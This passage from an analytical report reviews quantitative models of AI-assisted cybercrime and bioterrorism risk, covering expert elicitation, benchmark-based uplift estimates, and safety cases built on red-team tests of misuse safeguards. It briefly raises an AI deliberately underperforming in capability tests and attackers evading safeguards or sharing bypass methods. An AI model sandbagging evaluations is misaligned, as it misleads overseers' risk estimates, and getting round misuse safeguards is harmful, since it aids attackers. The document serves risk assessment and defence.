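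In each draw, SaferAI takes all the values from a single expert to keep that person's views together. An expert who expects AI to attract many new attackers may also expect it to make them more successful, and mixing experts within a draw would hide how high that expert's total estimate is.

### What the nine models found

The study compares the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first is that of late 2025, when the best scores the study used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second is a hypothetical AI that can solve nearly every task in both benchmarks. Human experts made estimates for only one of the nine risk models, ransomware against smaller businesses, so the comparison below uses estimates from AI models playing the part of experts for all nine to keep them consistent.

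| Attacker | Attack | Expected losses with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Invoice fraud by email | Higher (largest increase) |
| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Stealing passwords to sell | Higher |
| Criminal group | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| Criminal group | Ransomware, smaller business | Higher |
| Criminal group | Ransomware, large business | Lower |
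| Capable state-level group | Sabotage of a regional power company | Higher |
| Capable state-level group | Sabotage of a major power company | Higher |
| Leading state | Espionage against a weapons maker | Lower |

Estimates of total risk rose well above their late-2025 level with AI that solves nearly all the benchmark tasks. None of the four main quantities explained most of the change across the models, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI also showed no clear tendency to help weak attackers more than strong ones.

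The two decreases are odd, since an attacker can choose not to use a tool that doesn't help. The simulated experts argued that AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* identifies as a second cause, unrelated to AI's usefulness.

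For quantities such as the number of attackers, the study uses a distribution with a lowest value $a$, a most likely value $m$ and a highest value $b$, whose average is

$$\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

If the baseline runs from 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to 8 to 12, the average is 10. The number of attackers then appears to fall by about a quarter, even though the best guess is the same. This effect could also be hiding real increases in the other seven models.

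The team asked 43 cybersecurity specialists to serve as human experts, and nine agreed. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. They differed much more on quantities without a natural maximum, such as the number of attackers or the size of losses, where the simulated experts were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so being 70% too low on three quantities would make the total 37 times too low. At both levels of AI ability, the human experts expected a much larger rise in total risk than the simulated experts did, more than ten times larger in some comparisons.

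The human estimates were also very skewed. Their average was above the 75th percentile, so a minority of very high values accounted for much of the expected loss.

Much of the disagreement was about whether people stay out of ransomware because they lack technical skill. Some human experts thought AI would let new groups start on their own. Others said the main obstacle is getting accepted by an established gang, and noted that one gang asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. The human experts also disagreed about whether existing groups would want to attack more often, since more attacks could attract the police. The simulated experts were divided over technical skill too. They agreed that a weak AI would bring in few new groups, but disagreed more as the assumed AI became more capable. Surveys of people who have left these groups might help settle how much skill matters, but a harder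 hacking benchmark would not.

The study recommends using its results for comparisons, such as deciding which attacks to defend against first, and not basing decisions on the exact numbers. Its comparisons between scenarios also deserve caution, because the shape of a range can change the average a lot.

### A $68 billion estimate

Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of one AI model on cybercrime worldwide. They started from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate combines data on security spending with results scaled up to the world from surveys of British businesses and American individuals. It leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. For comparison, victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but most victims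 probably never report their losses.

They divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For each type, they multiplied the number of extra attempts AI would cause by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. They assumed the model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released without restrictions on who could use it. Some rows below combine several types.

| Type of attack | Baseline harm per year | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm per year |
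|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account theft by phishing | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | $40 billion | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | $85 billion | 15% | 20% | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller businesses | $55 billion | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft, large businesses | $150 billion | 10% | 60% | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks on hardened targets, suppliers, infrastructure and whole countries | $90 billion | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $0.25 billion |
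| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

Only two of these inputs, the $500 billion total and the 60%, come from outside evidence. The 60% comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten tries. Anterola and colleagues chose the other values, including how the $500 billion divides between types of attack and how many extra attempts AI would cause, and describe them as illustrative.

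The test result has surprisingly little effect on the total. Six successes in ten tries are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, which would put the total between about $58 billion and $76 billion. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, because the assumptions about phishing, common malware, email fraud and smaller ransomware attacks don't depend on the test. A developer therefore can't learn much from the calculation about whether its new model is more dangerous than the last one.

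Anterola and colleagues call the $68 billion an upper bound because it ignores AI's benefits for defenders. But it also leaves out any help that AI gives to attacks that would have happened anyway, so the true figure could be higher or lower. If those attacks succeeded as often as the extra ones in the first five rows, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

The estimated gross harm added by releasing such a model to the public stays above $1 billion a year even under large changes to the inputs. With a baseline of $100 billion, the added harm is still $13.6 billion. If defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from the four categories of common, mostly small crimes, about $18 billion would remain. The estimate for vetted users, $0.32 billion in the central case, is much less certain because it depends on unsourced guesses about how well vetting keeps criminals out.

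The conclusion about public release is robust largely because $1 billion is small compared with the total cost of cybercrime. Any model that raised a $500 billion total by just 0.2% would add $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the $1 billion in California's law refers to a single incident, while their total adds up millions of crimes, many costing around $10,000 each. A billion dollars of fraud spread across many separate crimes is a serious harm, but it is not the kind of catastrophe the law describes.

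### Worms and power grids

The same table can be used to estimate how often AI would cause a very costly single incident. In two of the ten types of attack, disruption of critical infrastructure and compromise of a whole country's systems, the average success costs more than $1 billion. Under the assumed values, AI would add 0.0026 successes a year in these two categories, or about one every 380 years. These successes add almost nothing to the $68 billion, so Anterola and colleagues had little reason to refine the estimate of their frequency. For someone worried about catastrophes, however, that estimate may be the most important number in the calculation.

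The estimate is very weak. The baseline assumes 60 attempts a year to disrupt infrastructure, with six successes costing $3 billion each. Disasters of that size would be hard to miss, and the public record contains far fewer than six a year. Average costs are also misleading. The table implies that AI would add 0.35 successful attacks a year on software suppliers, at an average cost of $500 million. If one in 20 of those attacks cost more than $1 billion, AI would add 0.0175 attacks of that size a year, over six times as many as in the other two categories combined.

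Two of SaferAI's nine models cover attacks on power grids. The larger attack cuts power to about a million customers and causes billions of dollars in losses. The simulated experts thought that the AI of late 2025 could not yet give meaningful help with the most sophisticated part of this attack, but that an AI able to solve nearly all the benchmark tasks probably could. A gradual rise in benchmark scores might therefore help attackers little at first and then remove an important obstacle. Too few attacks of this kind have occurred to check that prediction, and nobody can run a realistic trial comparing them with and without AI.

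Computer worms are harder still to fit into the formula, because a worm copies itself from one machine to another, so a single release can have almost any number of victims. If each infected machine infects 1.1 others on average, then after 20 rounds of spreading, the newest group of infected machines is 6.7 times as large as the first group. If AI raised the average to 1.3, it would be 190 times as large as the first. A small improvement in spreading can therefore greatly increase the harm, until the worm runs out of vulnerable machines or defenders stop it. Halstead and Righetti examined AI-enabled worms in a 2025 report for GovAI, which Murray and colleagues cite as an example of estimating how much a hypothetical test result would change the risk of a catastrophe.

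### Weak points of the method

The benchmarks are a poor match for much of what they are supposed to predict. The largest increase in the nine risk models was for email fraud, but neither benchmark tests whether an AI can deceive people. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges this gap and assumes that hacking ability is some indication of other abilities. By July 2026, Cybench had also become too easy to distinguish between the best AI models, which solved about 93% of it, according to Anterola and colleagues.

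Another problem is that the method for turning a score into an input for the model assumes that an AI which can solve one task can solve all the easier ones. But the best BountyBench agent in the study had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The modellers added up these ranks to get 113, then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the ranks added up to no more than 113. This gave them the first 14 tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. So the model treated the agent as able to solve 12 tasks it had failed and unable to solve the three hardest tasks it had solved, which may matter most to an attacker.

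Dependence between the inputs can change the total a lot. A higher chance of success should attract more attackers, but Murray and colleagues estimate the two separately and don't model the connection. If the high values in the invented example always occur together, and so do the low ones, losses are either $5 million or $225 million, and the average rises from $60 million to $115 million. A shared error has a similar effect. If an AI deliberately underperforms in tests, every estimate based on its scores will be too low.

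None of these models accounts for defence in detail. SaferAI left it out partly because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That assumption seems reasonable for small businesses, many of which are slow even to install security updates, but less so for email fraud, where a few large providers can improve their filters for everyone. AI that finds software flaws can help either side, depending on who finds a flaw first and how quickly the owner fixes it. An estimate that leaves out defence is still useful for showing how much defenders would have to prevent.

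The nine models probably also understate extreme losses, partly because the experts' ranges describe average damage and partly because the loss distribution is capped, so the simulation can never draw a higher value. The cap prevents absurd results, but it also rules out a disaster worse than the experts had in mind. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the tail separately.

### Would it be better to ask directly?

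Researchers could instead ask experts directly how much AI will increase losses from ransomware. Murray and colleagues give good reasons for going into more detail. Narrow questions are easier to answer, a detailed model shows which step holds attackers back, and two people who disagree can find out where. But a list of steps will miss some ways of succeeding that an expert would have allowed for in an overall judgement. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer separate questions, so the combined estimate may not describe any attack that could happen.

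Whether decomposition is more accurate than a direct estimate depends largely on how the errors combine. Suppose a model multiplies ten quantities, and each estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically off by a factor of about 3.6. If they all go in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of 58. An expert whose direct estimate is usually off by a factor of five would do worse than the model in the first case and far better in the second. The errors would be closer to the second case if the estimates came from experts who share an overly pessimistic or optimistic view of AI, or from five simulated experts based on the same AI model.

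Anterola and colleagues found a large discrepancy of this kind. For attacks on large businesses, multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a success rate of 8.4%, while the test on the simulated network gives 60%. They treat these as two estimates of the same quantity and do not explain the sevenfold difference. However, the step probabilities come from the ransomware model for smaller businesses, and several match its baseline for attackers without AI. The 60% is the score of an AI working alone in a laboratory, from a fixed starting point inside the exercise. Comparing the two figures therefore provides little evidence about which method is better.

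Nobody has compared decomposed and direct estimates of AI's effect on cybercrime with a known outcome. Until someone does, it makes sense to collect both and examine any large difference between them. Decomposed models are worth building even if their totals turn out no more accurate than direct estimates, because they help defenders decide what to work on.

### What the attacks of autumn 2026 can confirm

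Reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks rose in autumn 2026. The increase supports the models' general prediction that AI would increase cybercrime and counts against the view that criminals would find AI useless. It provides much less evidence about the size of the effect.

The number of AI-assisted attacks can rise without any increase in total attacks. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks every month and the share using AI goes from 10% to 40%, the number of AI-assisted attacks quadruples. The count may also rise because investigators are getting better at recognising AI's involvement or looking for it more often. A rise in total attacks would be more informative, but the models also need data on how many attacks succeeded and how much they cost, and those figures usually take longer to appear.

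Even good data on losses might not settle the question. An extra $68 billion would be a 13.6% increase on a baseline of $500 billion, and cybercrime often changes by more than that for other reasons. For example, the SaferAI study cites a report by the analysis firm Chainalysis that ransomware payments fell by about 36% in 2024. Murray and colleagues point out that AI abilities and attacks are both changing quickly, which makes it hard to attribute a trend to a particular level of AI ability. Analysts would also have to track both open-weight models and models that companies run themselves, because attackers can use either.

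Large, specific predictions would be easier to check. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that the average group will launch substantially more attacks that both lock and steal data once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench. Security firms could look for that rise, provided they count attacks the same way before and after. If a model predicted a tenfold increase in losses and consistent records showed no change, that would be strong evidence against the model.

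The autumn's attacks provide very little evidence about the risk of a billion-dollar incident. Even if AI had raised the annual chance of such an incident to 10%, far above the rate implied by Anterola and colleagues' table, there would still be a 97% chance of seeing none in any three months.

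## Risk models for AI-assisted bioterrorism

Righetti has no recorded losses to start from, so he begins with the number of people in the world who could cause an epidemic. His model, published by the research organisation GovAI, covers attacks in which one to five people, not acting for a state or terrorist organisation, make and release a virus. An attack counts if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He chose such small groups partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. The model leaves out states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so he treats his figures as closer to a lower bound on biological risk from AI than to an estimate of the total.

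### Six parameters

The model multiplies six quantities:

$$\text{deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

| | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | People with a given education and enough money | Statistics on degrees and wealth |
| $L$ | Chance of making a known virus in a working laboratory | Expert survey, error rates in other skilled work |
| $O$ | Chance of getting past all other practical obstacles, including the police | Past plots and crimes |
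| $R$ | Share who would spend at least a month trying in a given year | Past plots, expert survey |
| $E$ | Chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people | Private conversations with experts |
| $D$ | Deaths if it does | Natural pandemics |

Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else with enough money.

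The estimate of the number of people is the best supported by evidence. US universities award about 2,600 relevant PhDs a year. He multiplies this by 16 to include earlier graduates, by 0.6 for those who could afford an attempt, and by 3.5 for the rest of the world. The result is about 87,000, which he raises to 150,000 after comparing it with other sources. He estimates that the other groups contain about 20 million STEM graduates and 200 million other people.

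Experts disagree far more about laboratory success. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed. In 2024, Rose and colleagues asked 12 experts, who gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled people a 55–75% chance. The survey by Williams and colleagues implied about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for PhDs. Righetti also used error rates from surgery and gliding as a rough check. He settled on 1% for STEM graduates and 20% for PhDs.

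These rates depend on how long people keep trying. Drawing on past plots, the survey, and data on diets and gym memberships, he assumes that about half of attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, 32% would last three months and 8% would last a year. The survey's median answers imply that 63% of successes among STEM graduates come from people who work on it for at least a year. Most novices would stop within the first three to six months, so AI would have to help them before then to make a large difference.

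$O$ is the share of people who would not be caught or stopped, although the summary table describes it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The section on $O$ calls nearly the same figures success rates, and multiplies by them to get the number of people who could complete an attack. The figures are also higher for biologists than for novices, which makes sense only for a success rate. The figure for STEM graduates is 33% in the summary, 26% in the detailed tables and 50% in the accompanying text. The evidence is too indirect to show which is right. It includes attempts by individuals to get biological weapons of any kind (about 21% succeeded), plots against US presidents (2 of 32 injured the target) and elaborate heists (18 of 23 succeeded).

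Righetti estimates $E$ by multiplying a 40% chance that a known virus could cause such an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that can, and an 80% chance that it then spreads despite countermeasures. That gives 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He withholds most of his reasoning for security, so outsiders can't check it. He uses 2.5 million deaths for $D$. Most of the estimates he compared had averages between 1 million and 4.5 million, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

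### How many people would try

The weakest input is $R$. Righetti sets it at 0.3 per million people per year for biology PhDs, 0.03 for STEM graduates and 0.01 for others. The ranges for the first two groups run from a tenth of these values to ten times them.

One of his comparisons is with plots to assassinate US presidents. He counts 32 since the Second World War. The main text gives the rate as 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, but the appendix gives one per 400 million, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix is right, because 175 million adults over nearly 80 years is about 14 billion person-years, so the main text's rate is over 30 times too high. The appendix's overall best guess is one person in a billion per year, 30 times lower than the value the model uses for STEM graduates.

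The model's value of 0.03 per million also implies 0.6 serious attempts a year, or about 18 in 30 years, if it applies to all 20 million STEM graduates. Righetti estimated about two in 30 years from the historical record, after allowing for attempts that never became public. That allowance might be too small, because specialists told him that the number of people in the US who intend to use one particular toxin could be more than 30 times the public count. So 0.03 could be roughly right if nearly all attempts stay hidden, but the case for it is weaker than it appears in the main text.

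### From a trial result to an annual risk

The model converts a test result into an estimate of risk. In the hypothetical test, 100 STEM graduates have three months in a laboratory to produce a virus about as complex as influenza. One group uses the best AI available, without refusals, and the other uses the internet and AI from 2023. Righetti asks what would follow if AI raised the success rate by ten percentage points. His scenario also requires AI to help STEM graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists scores at 7 out of 9. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5.

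Nobody has run this trial. Hong and colleagues ran a real trial that covered only parts of such work, and the 95% interval for AI's effect ended below ten percentage points. A trial of 100 people would also be rather small, because detecting a rise from 1% to 11% with 80% power takes about 85 people in each group.

The table below uses the rounded values from his summary. Arrows show what changes when AI reaches both thresholds.

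| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Success outside the laboratory | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People who could do it | 20,000 → 40,000 | 66,000 → 726,000 | 66,000 → 660,000 |
| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.044 | 0.0007 → 0.013 |

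Adding the groups gives 0.0087 expected attacks per year without the AI and 0.069 with it. If 20% of attacks cause an epidemic, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.17% to 1.4%. If each epidemic kills 2.5 million people, expected deaths rise from about 4,300 to 34,000 a year.

Righetti's published results are lower:

| | Without the AI (90% interval) | With the AI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
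| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | about 1% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Only about a third of the increase comes directly from the trial result. If STEM graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% and nothing else changes, the rounded values give an annual probability of 0.57%. The rest of the rise to 1.4% comes from assuming that AI would also double the success rate of biology PhDs, raise everyone else's tenfold, and double the share of non-PhDs who try. The trial would not test these three assumptions, though they are reasonable guesses, since an AI that helped STEM graduates so much would presumably help other people too.

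Trial participants also differ from attackers in that they have a financial incentive to keep going for three months. Righetti assumes that only 32% of attackers who put in a month would last that long. If AI helped only that 32%, and by ten points each, the average gain across all attackers who put in a month would be about three points. The true gain could be larger, because some attackers would continue for much longer than three months, and early progress might persuade others not to give up.

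### Why the rounded values give different results

Righetti used Monte Carlo simulation, as Murray and colleagues do for cyberattacks, and drew 100,000 sets of input values from his ranges. His headline figures are medians of the results. Some of the rounded inputs are close to the median of their range, and others are closer to the mean.

This matters most for the death toll. He gives it a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million and generally assumes lognormal distributions, which have a long upper tail. A lognormal distribution with that range has a median of 1 million and an average of about 2.7 million, so the 2.5 million in the table is close to the average. Multiplying 0.15% by the median of 1 million gives 1,500 deaths a year, which is much closer to the published 2,000 than the 4,300 calculated from the rounded values.

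Adding the medians for separate groups also doesn't give the median for all of them together. The separate estimates for the chance of an attack are 0.35% a year for biology PhDs, 0.1% for STEM graduates and 0.05% for others, which sum to 0.5%, but the simulated figure for all three together is 1%. The combined figure is higher because any group's rate could be far above its median, and one such group is enough to make the total high.

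The chance of an epidemic next year is the average of the simulated probabilities, which is well above the median when the distribution is this skewed. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, the published intervals imply an average annual probability of about 0.35% without the AI and 2.6% with it, and average deaths of about 8,000 and 58,000 a year. That is a difference of 50,000 deaths a year, about four times the 12,000 that Righetti reports as the effect of the AI. Neither figure is wrong, but "expected deaths" normally means the average, so readers could easily mistake 12,000 for the difference in averages.

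### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows how the result without the AI changes when one input moves from the bottom to the top of Righetti's 90% range and the others stay at their rounded values. The input moves for all three groups at once.

| Input varied | Annual probability | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 4,300 |
| Number of people | 0.06% to 0.43% | 1,500 to 11,000 |
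| Laboratory success | 0.03% to 0.49% | 900 to 12,000 |
| Success outside the laboratory | 0.09% to 0.29% | 2,200 to 7,300 |
| Share who would try | 0.02% to 2.0% | 500 to 50,000 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 0.09% to 0.35% | 2,200 to 8,700 |
| Death toll | 0.17% | 170 to 17,000 |

The estimated probability varies by a factor of 100 depending on the share of people who would try, compared with a factor of about 14 for laboratory success. Even a perfect laboratory trial would therefore leave most of the uncertainty. Governments may know more than the public about failed and abandoned plots, and Righetti thinks they have the best chance of narrowing the range. He doesn't expect further public research to narrow it much.

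Trials are still more useful for estimating how much AI changes the risk. If only a tenth as many people would try as Righetti assumes, both the baseline risk and the risk with AI are ten times lower, but AI still multiplies the risk by the same factor. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on the baseline, though. Anterola and colleagues applied the framework from their cybercrime estimate to biological attacks and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical estimate.

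The effects of AI on ability and on motivation also multiply. In Righetti's simulations, median deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when laboratory success among STEM graduates rose to 10%, and below 33,000 when the share who try rose to one per million. When both rose, median deaths exceeded 100,000. AI would probably affect both, because people are more willing to start a project they expect to finish. Publicity about AI and biological weapons could also lead more people to try, even if the AI were not very helpful.

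### Barriers that depend on each other

People who succeed in the laboratory are probably better than average at everything else an attack requires. Righetti therefore raises $O$, but by judgement instead of by modelling the correlation. One of his reviewers found the two success rates too intertwined to estimate separately. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect correlation between stages in their cyber model.

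Treating the barriers to an attack as independent can understate the risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of STEM graduates are unusually capable. All of them can do the laboratory work and half could also overcome the other obstacles, so 0.5% of graduates could complete an attack. The other 99% can't do the laboratory work and would have only a 20% chance of overcoming the other obstacles. The average chance of overcoming those obstacles is therefore about 20%, and multiplying it by 1% gives 0.2%, less than half the true figure.

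If AI enables another 10% of graduates to do the laboratory work, all of them from the less capable majority, the share who can do that work rises elevenfold. Only a fifth of these new people would get past the other obstacles, so the share who could complete an attack rises only fivefold, to 2.5%. If AI also raises their chance of getting past the other obstacles to 50%, the share who could complete an attack rises elevenfold too, to 5.5%.

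Righetti leaves $O$ unchanged in his AI scenario because he expects AI's help with planning to roughly offset the lower average capability of the people it brings in. In the example, the two effects cancel only if AI closes the whole gap between the capable 1% and everyone else. If it doesn't, his scenario overstates the increase among STEM graduates. An AI that helped with laboratory work but gave poor advice about everything else would add much less risk than the trial result suggests.

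He also considers an AI that helps identify more dangerous viruses in addition to all this. The annual probability rises only from about 1% to 1.3%, but median deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year because he raises the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. Two AI models with similar effects on the chance of an epidemic could therefore differ greatly in expected harm, and a trial that counts successes would not show the difference.

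The model also leaves out other routes, such as recruiting someone with a skill the attacker lacks, so the true chance of success could be higher than the product. If making a virus became easier, people who would otherwise have used explosives might try it, which would raise $R$.

### What the reviewers thought

Six experts on biology, terrorism or biosecurity and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti asked them to spend about five hours on it and paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400. The reviewers estimated every parameter, saw the overall answer their estimates implied, and could then give a different one.

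| | Annual probability | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.05% | 2,000 → 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers (median) | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 |
| Six experts (median) | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 |

The estimates agree most closely on the baseline. The experts expected AI to have a smaller effect than Righetti did. Their median estimate was that 350,000 people could make a virus with its help, compared with his 981,000. Some reviewers considered raising the share of people who would try but decided this was too speculative. Without that increase, the rounded values give an annual probability of 0.8% in the AI scenario instead of 1.4%.

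The experts' medians are also hard to reconcile. They imply that AI would triple the chance of an epidemic but raise deaths by only 40%, although nothing in the scenario makes epidemics milder. The individual experts weren't necessarily inconsistent, because with six people, the medians for different questions can come from different people. But the mismatch is a reason to put little weight on any single median from such a small group.

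These figures are similar to Righetti's, but that is only weak evidence that he is right, because the reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning and answered within his six-parameter structure. They also saw a summary of each other's answers before making final changes, and he contacted those whose answers contained clear errors or inconsistencies. He acknowledges that people who know more about the evidence are also more likely to anchor on his numbers. Individual reviewers also disagreed strongly, despite the similar medians. For some parameters, one reviewer's 90% range didn't overlap with another's.

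Some features of the review made it more independent. Righetti looked for experts with different published views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended superforecasters whose views he didn't know. The reviewers also gave a quick estimate for each parameter before reading the evidence for it. Comparing these with their final estimates would be a good way to measure how much the draft influenced them.

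The larger survey by Williams and colleagues comes closer to an outside check on Righetti's estimates, since its 68 respondents hadn't seen them. Their median estimate for all human-caused epidemics was 0.3% a year, and Righetti reports that he didn't know this figure when he made his own estimate of 0.15%. But he had used answers from the survey to help set several of his parameters, so the two results share some evidence.

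### From safeguard tests to remaining uplift

All these estimates assume that nobody adds safeguards when AI reaches the thresholds. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and outside researchers, describes how a developer could estimate the uplift that remains after adding safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system stays below some level.

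Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Paid testers then try to get the protected model to answer them, and the developer records how long this takes. If a tester does something that would get a real user banned, the developer adds the time it would take to regain access, which a separate test estimates. The result is a curve, $E(r)$, for the time a person has to spend evading safeguards to get $r$ requests answered. (This $E$ has nothing to do with Righetti's.)

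The method treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose an attacker makes $Q$ useful requests a day, and let $p_{\text{free}}(t)$ be the chance of success after $t$ days with an unprotected model. With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same chance of success later:

$$p_{\text{safe}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{free}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

The remaining uplift, in expected harm per year, is then

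$$a\,D\int_0^\infty \left[p_{\text{safe}}(t) - p_{\text{none}}(t)\right] f_T(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the average damage per success, $p_{\text{none}}$ is the chance of success without the model, and $f_T$ describes how long attackers keep trying. (The published formula for the risk without AI contains $p_{\text{free}}$ where it should have $p_{\text{none}}$, presumably by mistake.)

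Suppose that each month of work adds one percentage point to an attacker's chance of success with an unprotected model and 0.2 points without a model, and that every attacker gives up after six months. The unprotected model raises the chance of success from 1.2% to 6%, an uplift of 4.8 points. If evading safeguards takes half the attacker's time, the chance of success falls to 3% and the uplift to 1.8 points. If it takes five of the six months, the attacker would do better to ignore the model, and the uplift is zero.

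The shape of the curve matters as well as its height. If an attacker can spend one week finding a method that works for every request, the chance of success is still about 5.8%, and the safeguards remove only about 5% of the uplift. Evaluators who stop a test after the first few answers could mistake this one-time delay for one that recurs with every request.

Righetti assumes that half of attackers give up whenever the required effort doubles, and this assumption can supply the distribution $f_T$. It implies that safeguards that double the total time to success will stop about half of the people who would have succeeded with AI. Stopping 90% of them would require making the work take ten times as long, which is a demanding standard. The evidence behind these figures is uncertain, since Righetti's estimate of the share of attackers who would last a year ranges from 2% to 30%.

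### Which inputs are judgement

$E(r)$ is the only input to this calculation that comes from the safeguard tests. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long attackers persist and how often they would succeed without AI. They also estimate $p_{\text{free}}$ and $Q$, partly using tests of what the model can do. Even $E(r)$ depends on expert judgement about whether the requests are representative, whether the testers are at least as good as real attackers, and how much time attackers could save by using illegal methods that the testers can't try.

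Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values, although too much caution would produce false alarms. Two of the assumptions seem especially doubtful for AI misuse. One is that the number of attempts stays fixed, whereas Righetti expects a capable AI to attract more attackers. The other is that attempts are independent, but if someone publishes a method for evading the safeguards, every attacker's chances improve at once.

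They examine that case by simulating a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the estimated risk takes three months to exceed the limit because attackers need time to use the answers. A developer who could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act before the risk exceeded the limit. The three months come from illustrative inputs, and the delay could be much shorter for attacks that need only a few answers. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends a continuous signal of risk while the model is in use, for example from ongoing tests or rewards for people who report weaknesses. It also presents the method as something developers will adapt to their own circumstances.

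If safeguards removed about 90% of the risk that AI adds, as respondents to the survey by Williams and colleagues forecast, Righetti's median annual probability would fall from 1.05% to about 0.24%. But that forecast assumed that the weights of leading models stay private, which no single developer can guarantee.

An attacker blocked by one model's safeguards may use another model. Suppose that, in the six-month example, a slightly weaker open-weight model would give the attacker a 4% chance of success. Perfect safeguards on the stronger model would then reduce the chance from 6% to 4%, not to the 1.2% expected without AI. A developer that used the 1.2% figure as its baseline would credit its safeguards with removing all 4.8 percentage points of uplift, when they had removed only two.

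## Whether the estimates can support risk thresholds

The main laws and company policies on catastrophic AI risk describe the harm they aim to prevent, but none gives a maximum acceptable probability. Anyone comparing an estimate with a limit therefore has to choose that probability themselves.

### The limits in force

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It sets no minimum probability for such an incident. Presumably a chance of one in 100 per year would count as material and one in a billion wouldn't, but a developer and a regulator could disagree about nearly any probability in between.

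The definition covers three kinds of incident: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and a model evading control. As written, it seems to leave out attacks by a ransomware gang that closely supervises its AI, however much damage they do. The law therefore doesn't address much of the harm in the cybercrime models.

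The law also excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). The baseline is therefore what people can find without foundation models. A developer can discount information already in libraries, but can't excuse a dangerous answer just because a competitor's chatbot also gives it.

Large developers have to publish a safety framework with their own capability thresholds, and summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. Much therefore depends on what each company has written in its framework.

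European rules come closer to formally comparing an estimate with a limit. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, and to release a model only if the risks are acceptable. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a range, or a word such as "moderate". To decide what is acceptable, companies define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and they may add risk estimates. They must also include a safety margin for weak tests and safeguards that fail, but the code doesn't specify how large it should be.

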